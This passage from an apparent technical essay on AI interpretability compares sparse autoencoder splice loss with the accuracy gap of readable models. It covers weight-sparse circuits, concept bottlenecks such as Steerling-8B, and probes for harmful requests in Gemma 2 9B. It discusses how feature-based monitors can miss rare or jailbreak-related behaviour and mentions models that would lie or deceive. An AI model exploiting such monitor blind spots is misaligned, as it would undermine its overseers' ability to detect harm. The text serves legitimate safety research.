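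To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% on the correct token. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which a layer reads or writes. All nodes outside the set were frozen at their average activation. The nodes in the set and the non-zero weights between them form a circuit, whose size is the number of those weights. The overall score is the geometric mean of the circuit sizes over the 20 tasks.

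The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 weights. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

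Reading a circuit can also show where it will fail. One model works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.05 over 40, the same as one open bracket over 20. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

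Even with small circuits, the team took about a day to interpret each of the three it studied by hand, and in harder tasks many nodes had more than one role. Freezing nodes at their averages is also a fairly lenient test. A stricter test swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing, and the circuits passed it only on some tasks. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of individual non-zero weights had an interpretable role, far more than in dense models.

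### What weight sparsity costs

When the model's total size is fixed, using fewer non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights reduces both circuit size and loss. This is possible because a weight's position also carries information, about 20 bits if there are a million possible positions and 30 bits if there are a billion. Training on more text lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

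Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Part of the extra compute is due to hardware, since GPUs multiply large blocks of numbers at once and save little time when the zeros are scattered. Training also leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

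The models contain one dense part, a table that adds a fixed score to each possible next token based on the current token. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. The table lowers the loss, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow each other. Anyone can read an entry, so a dense addition to a sparse model isn't necessarily opaque.

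Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one. They trained the two side by side with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. A bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. When the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. The team suggests training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would save compute, but a bridge introduces reconstruction error, which a sparse model used by itself does not have.

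### Concept bottlenecks and side channels

A concept bottleneck leaves most of the network unchanged but adds a step before the output. The network first rates how strongly each concept on a list is present, and a second part, often a simple weighted sum, makes the prediction from those ratings alone. For example, an image classifier might predict "cat" because it rates "whiskers" and "tail" highly.

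Researchers have since put such layers into language models, including one described in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024). Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues report in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) that their models classify texts about as accurately as opaque ones, and sometimes more accurately. But sorting texts into a few categories requires far fewer concepts than predicting the next word.

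Bottlenecks often lose accuracy because a fixed list of concepts is unlikely to cover everything that helps with prediction, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). Builders therefore add a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that the network can use for anything the concepts leave out. The PlanCraft hybrid gained accuracy in a similar way by adding a language model to its rules, and the dense channel beside an SAE has a comparable role.

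In an invented example, a model has to predict "cooks", "cooked", "plays" or "played", which are equally common. The only named concept is the topic, cooking or sport. An ordinary model also works out the tense from the text and always predicts correctly. The side channel gets the tense right 99% of the time.

| Model | What it uses | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | nothing | 1.39 |
| Concepts only | topic | 0.69 |
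| Concepts and side channel | topic, and tense with 99% accuracy | 0.06 |
| Ordinary model | topic and tense | 0.00 |

The concepts-only model has an accuracy gap of 0.69 nats, and the channel recovers 0.64 nats of it, or 92%. But the channel accounts for 48% of the model's total improvement over guessing, and the concepts cannot explain why the model chose "cooked" over "cooks". A user who sees only the model's accuracy might miss this and conclude that interpretability barely reduces accuracy.

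In general, let $L_{\text{concepts}}$ be the lowest loss that a model can reach from the concepts alone. Then

$$\underbrace{L_{\text{concepts}}-L_{\text{opaque}}}_{\text{gap without the channel}}=\underbrace{L_{\text{concepts}}-L_{\text{channel}}}_{\text{recovered by the channel}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{channel}}-L_{\text{opaque}}}_{\text{remaining gap}}$$

The recovered part is also a lower bound on what the channel carries. If we replace the channel's numbers with their averages over many texts, the model has only the concepts to work from, so its loss must rise to at least $L_{\text{concepts}}$. It may rise further, because the model did not learn to work without the channel. This test is a kind of splice, in which the readable part of the activation replaces the whole. Adding a side channel therefore turns an accuracy gap into unexplained content inside the model, which is at least as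 large, in nats, as the improvement in accuracy.

### Steerling-8B

The largest language model of this kind appears to be Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters and comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe it, and all the figures below are the developer's own. The model's concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer, and divides the activation into three parts:

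$$h=\sum_i k_i K_i+\sum_j u_j U_j+\varepsilon$$

The first sum covers more than 33,000 named concepts, each with a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a direction $K_i$. The second covers about three times as many "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the individual concepts and the residual.

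Training adds three losses to the usual prediction loss. The first compares the strengths of the named concepts with labels that another model assigned to the training text. These labels mark whole passages, so the loss combines each concept's strengths on individual tokens into one value for the passage. If a concept has strengths of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 on three tokens, its combined strength is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.86. The second loss trains the unknown concepts to rebuild what the named ones leave out, and the third discourages overlap between the two sets.

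The automatic names seem reasonably good. People who saw the words most associated with a concept rated these names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, versus 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* claims that this design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". This is misleading because the residual is defined as the difference between the activation and the other two parts, so the three always add up to the original activation. Unless someone edits a concept, the output layer receives what it would have received without the module. The module therefore works much like an SAE on the last layer with its reconstruction error added back. Unlike an ordinary SAE, it is trained together with the network, and randomly dropping the residual during training encourages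 the network to use the concepts. The earlier layers remain opaque, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the averages of open models of similar size, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, makes a similar claim about models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of interpretability on accuracy, because Steerling is also a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens within a block of text rather than just predict the next one. At the end of the main training run, it scored only 0.298 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge where guessing gives 0.25. Its developers blame a masking schedule that hid too many tokens. After a short trial of further training with less masking and different data, the score was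 0.416.

A cleaner test compares models with and without the concept module on the same data. Madsen and colleagues trained many such pairs of small models across a thousandfold range of compute, and conclude that the module causes a "small, fixed" change in the exponent of the scaling law. The gap in nats therefore varies with compute. In ordinary next-token models, the loss fell with compute $C$ in proportion to $C^{-0.060}$ without the module and $C^{-0.070}$ with it. If these trends continued, the models with the module would eventually become more accurate than those without it. More likely, the loss falls faster with the module because the concept list raises the loss most in the smallest models, an explanation the developers also give. The list makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling.

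These fits also give little information about the gap at full size. Steerling's loss is 2.72 nats. The fit for diffusion models without the module puts their irreducible loss at 2.66, with a 90% interval from 1.95 to 2.84. Such a model could therefore beat Steerling by at most 0.06 nats if the estimate is exact, but by as much as 0.77 nats if the true value is at the low end of the interval. Diffusion losses are also upper bounds on the true cross-entropy, so they are hard to compare with splice losses in ordinary models.

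### How much of Steerling's output the names explain

Madsen and colleagues measure the role of the concepts by their share of the score that the output layer gives a token. If the named concepts, unknown concepts and residual contribute a, b and c, then

$$\text{concept contribution}=\frac{|a|+|b|}{|a|+|b|+|c|}$$

Steerling averages 0.876, so the residual accounts for 12.4% of the total. Named concepts must explain less than 87.6%, because the formula also counts the unknown concepts, which have no names, as explained.

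Using absolute values can also understate how much the residual matters. If two contributions are 5 and −4 and the residual's is 1, the formula gives 90%, but the residual accounts for half of the token's score of 2.

Leaving out the residual would have made concept contribution 100%, but the developers kept it because a trial model with about one billion parameters was much less capable without it. Larger models may depend less on the residual, since concept contribution rose with scale.

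### Information that leaks through named concepts

The strength of a named concept can also encode information that the name doesn't describe, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the model in the verb example gives "cooking" a strength of 0.6 before "cooks" and 0.9 before "cooked". Both values correctly indicate that the topic is cooking, and the output layer can learn to predict the tense from the difference. The loss could then be low even with an empty side channel, but the explanation would show only "cooking", not the tense.

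The explanation might even correctly predict the effect of turning the concept down. Madsen and colleagues therefore distinguish between describing how a concept affects the output and naming everything the concept contains. Their example is a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender.

Their main defence is to replace the model's own concept strengths with the correct labels on some training steps. A label is either 0 or 1, so it cannot encode the tense. They do this on every step at the start of training and on about half the steps by the end of the main run. On the remaining steps, the model can still use the strengths for something else.

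The loss that discourages overlap between named and unknown concepts does not prevent leakage, because it changes only the unknown ones. If tense has already leaked into "cooking", this loss removes tense from the unknown concepts, where a user might have noticed that something was unexplained. The loss also measures only linear overlap. That overlap rose sharply in the last third of the main run, as the model relied more on its own concept strengths.

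Rounding each strength to on or off would limit a concept to one bit. Gao and colleagues tried something similar with their sparse circuits, allowing each node only two values. Two values were often enough, but some nodes needed more. For example, one node that tracks brackets has three meaningful levels: outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Rounding can block leakage, but it may also remove information that belongs to the concept.

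### Measuring and limiting side channels

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, test how much image classifiers depend on their side channels. They replace the channel's values with ones that do not depend on the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the percentage of images for which the prediction stays the same. With 1,000 images, the formula they use gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points, although they state it as 2.

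The score counts only changes in the predicted class. If removing the channel lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.99 to 0.60, the score stays the same, but the loss rises by 0.50 nats. The rise in loss would be a better measure for language models, where the whole distribution matters.

Classifiers that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their channels, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. They then added a penalty for any difference between predictions with and without the channel. On one task with celebrity photographs, a classifier that predicts whether a person is young scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Most of its largest weights moved from unlabelled numbers to concepts such as grey hair, which suggests that the channel had been almost unnecessary for that task. The study assumes that the concepts do not leak.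 If they do, some of the channel's information could have moved into them.

The penalty sometimes lowers accuracy much more. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them is right in all four cases. A side channel can solve the problem by supplying "first but not second" and "second but not first". These are combinations of known concepts, so a better rule for combining them would make the channel unnecessary. In an experiment on adding two handwritten digits, classifiers with simple, readable rules were accurate only when they depended completely on the channel, and those that didn't use it were very inaccurate.

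Other methods are less direct. Debot and Marra found that switching the channel off at random during training, as Steerling's developers do with the residual, reduced dependence on it less than the penalty did. Some builders train the channel to contain no information about the named concepts, but it can still carry any amount of other information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result with pictures of clothing. The channel varied little for some items that could be identified from the concepts, such as trousers and bags, and much more for shirts and T-shirts, which could not be distinguished that way. A user of that model would know which predictions to trust less. These experiments all used images and short lists of concepts, and Debot and Marra leave language to future work.

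## Comparing the two losses on one scale

For language models, researchers can measure both shortfalls in nats per token. Take one text and three models: the original network with loss $L$, the same network with SAE reconstructions spliced in, and a stand-alone readable model. Then

$$\text{splice loss}=L_{\text{splice}}-L,\qquad \text{accuracy gap}=L_{\text{readable}}-L$$

If the three losses are 2.70, 2.79 and 2.95, the splice loss is 0.09 nats and the accuracy gap is 0.25.

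The two differences are comparable only if all three models are tested on the same text and use the same tokenizer. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and a loss of 0.1 nats per token is a smaller loss per word for a model with longer tokens. The original network should also be the best opaque model available, because a weak one makes the accuracy gap look too small.

### What the published figures allow

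No study seems to report all three losses on the same text. The table below takes its splice loss figure from Delisle and Tan. The closest match in size for the accuracy gap comes from *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026).

Their model, the ParityTransformer, forces the input of every MLP through a sparse list of features. A formula computes each feature's direction from the feature's number, so the dictionary of directions is fixed and the network doesn't have to learn or store it. In the larger model, any two directions have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.04. The ParityTransformer learns to use these directions, whereas an SAE has to find the directions that a finished network already uses.

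The 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer reached a loss of 2.808 nats after training on 20 billion tokens. An ordinary transformer of the same size reached 2.828 after only 3 billion. Mack and colleagues matched the two models by loss, so the gap at equal training has to be estimated. Under the two scaling laws assumed earlier, training the ordinary model on 20 billion tokens would lower its loss to 2.55 or 2.57 nats, a gap of 0.24 to 0.26. The true gap is probably larger, because the ordinary model was trained on just over two tokens per parameter, and a model trained on so little text usually improves quickly with more.

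| | Pythia-1.4B with an SAE | ParityTransformer, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | splice loss | accuracy gap |
| Size | 0.108 nats, measured | 0.24–0.26 nats, estimated |
| Test text | Wikipedia | educational web pages |
| What the features replace | the residual stream at one layer | the input to all 24 MLPs |

The readable model loses more than twice as much here, but its features also have to cover much more of the network. When Poduval and colleagues spliced ordinary SAEs into four to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.4 nats, far more than the ParityTransformer's estimated gap. Which method loses more therefore depends on how much of the network the features have to cover. The ParityTransformer likely did better than the multi-layer SAEs partly because it trained with its bottlenecks in place, so each layer could adapt to the output of earlier ones.

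Comparing the losses in training compute has the same problem. GPT-4 with an SAE spliced in matched a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Mack and colleagues estimate that a ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of similar ability, so it matches an ordinary model trained with 7–12% of its compute. The percentages are close, but the first comes from a single splice in a very large network and the second from constraints throughout a small one. For weight-sparse transformers, the equivalent figure is only 0.1–1%.

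*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) tests the accuracy gap more cleanly by comparing four interpretable language models with an opaque one, all trained from scratch with the same kind of GPT-2 network inside. It reports perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so a ratio r between two perplexities is a gap of ln r nats. The models that had an unlabelled residual beside their concepts came within a small factor of the opaque model's perplexity. But a perplexity only 20% higher is a gap of 0.18 nats, about twice the splice loss of Llama-3.1-8B. With its residual switched off, the most accurate of the four did only roughly as well as a plain concept bottleneck, so its small gap depends on the opaque part of the model.

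Steerling-8B's gap is too uncertain to compare with a splice loss. Madsen and colleagues report that their small-scale experiments predicted the model's loss to within 0.11 nats, but an error that large could hide a gap the size of most of the single-layer splice losses.

### Equal losses with different meanings

Splice loss understates how much of a network people don't understand. Suppose a spliced network and a short readable program both lost 0.1 nats. A person could trace each of the program's predictions from beginning to end, but the spliced network's features would describe only the activations at one layer, leaving the layers before and after it unexplained. Even with a perfect SAE on the last layer, where the splice loss would be zero, nobody would know how the network had arrived at those activations.

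Attempts to describe more of a network can still leave much of it unexplained. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base. It finds features in the input to each MLP and uses them to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. With 360 active features per token across 36 layers, it left 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained on average. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder shift features to the layers where they were most useful lowered this by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The transcoder also does not explain attention.

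These percentages can't be converted into nats. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports an experiment on Gemma 3 4B in which a small set of the network's own neurons, after a linear correction, preserved its predictions better than transcoders did but left much more of the variance unexplained. Adding more terms to the reconstruction explained more variance without improving the predictions, so some of what transcoders capture seems not to affect the network's output.

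Readable language models are also only partly readable. In the ParityTransformer, information can reach an MLP only through the features, but attention still takes the ordinary activations as input. The features also need labels, and in an automated test these were less accurate than labels for the features of SAEs trained on ordinary models.

The two losses also do harm in different ways. The spliced network is used only for testing, so the SAE's errors matter mainly when they cause someone monitoring the features to miss a warning sign. People may deploy a stand-alone model, and its mistakes can then do harm directly.

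Published scores for world models written as programs are mostly accuracies, and two models with the same accuracy can have different losses in nats. The invented models below all predict which of two outcomes will happen and are right 90% of the time.

| Probability given to the favoured outcome | Accuracy | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 90% | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.69 |
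| 1 | 90% | infinite |

A model whose confidence varied from case to case could bring the loss down to almost 0.07 nats with the same accuracy.

### A certificate for the spliced network

A splice loss is an average over a sample of text, so it could be misleading if the sample was unlucky. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a guarantee that covers new text from the same source. It is an upper limit on the original network's average loss, calculated by way of the spliced network:

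$$R(M)\;\le\;R(P)+\epsilon+W\eta$$

- $R(M)$ is the average loss of the original network M on all text of the chosen kind.
- $R(P)$ is the average loss of the proxy P. This is the network with SAE reconstructions spliced in, using only features from a fixed pool. The pool contains every feature that was active somewhere in a calibration text of 2.24 million tokens.
- $\epsilon$ is the reconstruction loss gap, the average absolute difference in loss between the original network and the spliced network with all its features. Because it uses absolute values, passages that improve can't cancel those that get worse.
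- $\eta$ is the support mismatch, the share of new passages that need a feature outside the pool.
- $W$, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal write as Δ, is the largest possible difference between two losses.

The inequality follows from two bounds. The original network's loss can exceed the spliced network's by at most ε on average. Restricting the SAE to the pool does not change the loss on passages that need only pooled features, and can change it by at most W on the remaining share η.

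Ordinary cross-entropy has no maximum, so W would be infinite. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average each prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. A perfect prediction then has a loss of 1 bit, and the loss on any GPT-2 token is at most 16.6 bits.

For Llama-3-8B, the measured proxy loss is 6.206 bits, the loss gap is 0.915 bits and the mismatch is 0.0029. W is 16.97, so the right-hand side is 6.206 + 0.915 + (0.0029 × 16.97) = 7.17 bits. The three measurements come from a finite sample, so a 95% guarantee needs a margin for sampling error. With 10,000 passages, that margin is 0.75 bits, which raises the limit to 7.92 bits.

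| Model | Layer | Original loss (bits) | Proxy loss | Support mismatch | Certified limit | Even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 0.13% | 8.28 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 12 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 0.03% | 7.72 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 0.29% | 7.92 | 16.97 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below the loss of uniform guessing, and all three are. A stricter version, which allows for every possible pool of the same size, also passed with samples of 2,000 to about 5,000 passages. But uniform guessing is a very low standard, and a model that used only word frequencies would pass too. The original network's loss is also easier to certify directly, without an SAE, which gives a limit of 5.50 bits for Llama-3-8B. Certifying it through the SAE is useful only as a test of whether the SAE preserves enough information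 for the certificate to work.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested eight layers of Llama-3-8B. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, no amount of data could have brought the limit below the loss from guessing. The loss gap was 10.4 bits at layer 4 and 0.9 bits at layer 30. They found that reconstructions at early layers were less accurate and that later layers amplified the errors. Layers differed much less in GPT-2 Small.

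The method probably makes these results look worse than necessary. The SAEs for Llama were designed for 192 active features, but the test kept only 64 and used passages of only 32 tokens. At layer 16 the loss gap was 5.4 bits, or 3.8 nats, more than 40 times the splice loss that Delisle and Tan measured in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B with an SAE trained for 64 features. Most of the damage at layer 16 must therefore come from the particular SAE and test rather than from the layer itself.

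### Rare behaviour disappears in an average

Suppose a behaviour depends on one token in 100,000, and the SAE leaves out what the network needs to produce it. Suppose also that this costs 5 nats on that token, which means that the probability of the token falls by a factor of about 150, for example from 0.75 to 0.005. The behaviour has practically disappeared from the spliced network, but the effect on the average is only

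$$\frac{5}{100{,}000}=0.00005\ \text{nats per token}$$

A typical splice loss of 0.08 nats is 1,600 times as large as the 0.00005 nats due to the missing behaviour. If a developer added a feature that restored the behaviour completely, the splice loss would fall to 0.07995 nats, a change too small for anyone to notice.

A world model that omits a rare hazard has the same problem. For example, a readable model that predicts how a warehouse robot's surroundings will change might have no rule for a floor hatch that opens once in 100,000 steps. If the model gives this event a probability 150 times too low, the omission again adds 0.00005 nats per step. It lowers accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, compared with a gap of 8.9 points in PlanCraft.

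A program that gives the open hatch a probability of zero would have an infinite loss on any step when the hatch opens. A test would reveal this only if the hatch opened during it. The chance of that is about 1% in a test of 1,000 steps and reaches 95% at about 300,000 steps.

The certificate can't solve this problem, because it also bounds only an average. Llama's limit of 7.92 bits would still hold if about 40% of passages had the worst possible loss and the rest were perfect. More data wouldn't help much either, because researchers would need about 80 billion passages to estimate an average loss to within 0.00005 nats by the same kind of statistical argument.

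One of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's experiments shows the problem in real data. They removed every feature that occurred fewer than 50 times in the calibration text from Llama's pool, about 14% of the dictionary. Of the test passages, 88.5% needed at least one of the removed features, but the proxy's average loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. These features may be unimportant, but the average would also rise by 0.0001 bits if the network's loss rose by 5 nats on one token in 72,000. The certified limit rose from 7.9 to 22.9 bits, because it allows for the worst possible change on every passage that needs a missing feature. That increase made the guarantee useless, and neither result shows whether a rare feature mattered.

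The guarantee also applies only to text like the test text. The guaranteed limit stayed below the level of uniform guessing when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not when all the tokens were random. Random tokens are an extreme case, but dangerous behaviour may well depend on inputs that are rare or absent in ordinary text, such as those used in a deliberate attack.

So neither average shows which approach is safer. A spliced network with a loss of 0.08 nats may have lost the one behaviour that matters, while a readable model with a gap of 0.25 may have an explicit rule for it. It is just as possible that the spliced network keeps the behaviour and the readable model lacks it.

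### Measures for particular behaviours

The simplest remedy is to measure the loss only where the behaviour is at stake. If B is a set of tokens on which it depends, p is the original network's probability for the correct token and q is the substitute's, then

$$\Delta_B=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}\bigl(\ln p_t-\ln q_t\bigr)$$

In the SAE example, this is 5 nats instead of 0.00005. The substitute can be a spliced network or a readable language model, so the same prompts can test both. For a world model, B would be the moments when a hazard occurs or is about to occur.

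The correct answer depends on the purpose of the test. A test of accuracy uses what actually comes next, while a test of whether an SAE preserves a network's behavior should use what the network itself would write. If the original network would lie in reply to a question, an honest answer written by a human is the wrong standard for the SAE. Researchers can avoid choosing a correct answer by calculating the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on the selected prompts.

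Gao and colleagues already judge their weight-sparse circuits in this way. They propose explaining a capable model only on narrow kinds of text, such as examples of deception, and think this could help developers make a documented argument that a system is safe. Any such test is limited because someone has to think of the behaviour in advance and collect examples of it.

Researchers can also check whether the substitute makes the same choices as the original. A change in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the loss by only 0.04 nats but can reverse a decision between two actions, while a change from 0.95 to 0.55 raises it by 0.55 nats and leaves the decision unchanged. In Llama-3-8B, the spliced network with the best certificate agreed with the original about the most likely next token only 67% of the time, and its accuracy on three standard tests of common sense fell by 4 to 9 percentage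 points. For a world model, researchers can check whether a planner that uses it picks the same action as it would with a perfect model. This check also has to cover the relevant cases, since a planner with 99.9% agreement overall could still choose differently in every emergency.

When a single failure would be serious, the worst-case error matters more than any average. Random testing can put an upper bound on how often failures happen, but not on how bad they are. If there are no failures in n random tests, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. Developers can instead search for inputs that make the error as large as possible, or report the average error over the worst 0.1% of cases. A search can miss the worst input, so the largest error it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case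 error. If a program is small and has a finite number of states, developers may be able to check every state, but this shows only that the program follows its intended rules, not that the rules describe the world correctly.

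## Safety-relevant behaviour that sparse features miss

Suppose a developer wants to use a chatbot's SAE features to flag users' requests for help with something harmful. A low splice loss doesn't show that this will work, because the features could omit whatever marks a request as harmful while barely affecting the average loss. Researchers can test the approach more directly by training detectors on different parts of the activation and comparing their scores.

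### How the comparison works

The detector is usually a linear probe, which reports a property if a weighted sum of the vector's entries is high enough. Researchers collect texts with and without the property, record the activations, and train separate probes on the full activation h, the features f, the reconstruction ĥ and the reconstruction error e. Since h = ĥ + e, a probe with weights w on the full activation reads both parts at once:

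$$w^{\top}h = w^{\top}\hat h + w^{\top}e$$

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen text with the property above a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The toy SAE from the first section shows how a property can get lost. It reconstructed the activation of a French comment inside a program, (1.4, −0.8, 0), as (1.4, 0, 0), because the encoder missed the code. Ordinary French prose with the activation (1.4, 0, 0) gets the same reconstruction, so no detector that uses only the features or the reconstruction can tell the two texts apart. A probe on the full activation can distinguish them by the second entry, and so can a probe on the error.

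| Full activation | Reconstruction | Error | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | poor | The SAE kept the property |
| good | poor | good | The SAE left the property out |
| good | good | good | Both parts contain evidence of it |
| good | poor | poor | The evidence is clear only when the parts are added together |
| poor | poor | poor | A linear probe cannot read the property at this layer |

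If a probe works on the SAE's reconstruction but not on any small set of features, the SAE has kept the property but spread it over many features, so someone reading the labels could easily miss it. A good probe score shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. The score also doesn't show that the features are the right ones, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random directions did almost as well on probing tests.

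### Harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this method in a March 2025 research update. To test whether SAEs helped with a task that people outside interpretability care about, they tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful even if it contained a successful jailbreak, which is text meant to stop the model from refusing.

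The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks. Some harmless examples contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. Another 3,850 examples were used to test whether the probes worked on unfamiliar data. These came from different collections and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks not seen in training.

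The linear probe on the full activation at layer 20 scored 1.0 on the training data and at least 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Probes on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and were nearly perfect on similar test data, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. Smith and colleagues had expected SAE probes to do better there, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental differences between the two training collections than one that can use the full activation.

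These results alone don't show that the SAE lost anything, because harmful intent may not be a combination of a few concepts. A probe on the whole reconstruction avoids this problem, since it can use everything the SAE kept. The table shows how far its AUROC fell below that of a probe on the full activation.

| SAE | Training data | Similar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
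| With further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction seems to preserve harmful intent almost perfectly on similar data, but the original SAE's shortfall is 27 times as large on unfamiliar data. Anyone who tested only on similar data would conclude that the SAE had lost nothing important.

A fall in AUROC from 0.999 to 0.951 may also matter more than it appears to, because a monitor usually has to work at a low rate of false alarms, where small differences in AUROC can be important. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, the probe with an AUROC of 0.999 catches about 98% of harmful requests and the probe with 0.951 catches only about half. Real scores may be distributed differently.

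Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons for the sparse probes' poor results. Harmful intent may be a vague category that depends on the labeller's judgement, although it is then surprising that a linear probe detects it so well in new data. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions. It may also have features that capture accidental differences between the datasets as well as its other features capture harm, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to select the harm features.

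The SAE did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two collections responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have appeared to detect harm by detecting instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the main experiments. Some of the full-activation probe's success on unfamiliar data is therefore due to the SAE, though Smith and colleagues think they could have found the differences in other ways. They still decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

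### What the SAE's training text contributes

An SAE may miss harmful intent because it was trained on the wrong text. Kissane and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024 in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a study of the refusal direction in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, which is a direction in activation space that other researchers had linked to the model's refusals. An SAE trained on general web text could not reconstruct the direction from a few interpretable features. Its most relevant feature was coarse, and adding it to the activations controlled refusals less well than adding the direction itself. An SAE trained on chats was better at both reconstructing the direction and controlling refusals.

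This fits the earlier observation that training favours features common in the data, since web pages contain few examples of an assistant declining a request. SAEs may therefore miss some safety-relevant concepts only because their developers chose convenient training text, a choice that is easy to correct.

A lack of chat data in SAE training seems to explain only part of the problem in Gemma. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs entirely on chats and also trained existing SAEs further on chats. Both approaches improved the sparse probes by similar amounts, but further training closed only about half the gap to the full-activation probe. Adding the prompts from the probe's own training set to the SAE's training data made no significant difference, though it should have helped if the SAE had simply seen too few harmful requests.

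### Probes for 113 properties

Harmful intent might be an unrepresentative task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They ran most of their experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated some on Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

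With so many tasks, SAE probes were bound to win some by luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who doesn't know in advance which method is best. For each task, the practitioner tries five ordinary methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and measures its AUROC on separate test data. The researchers then repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs add something useful, the average test AUROC should rise.

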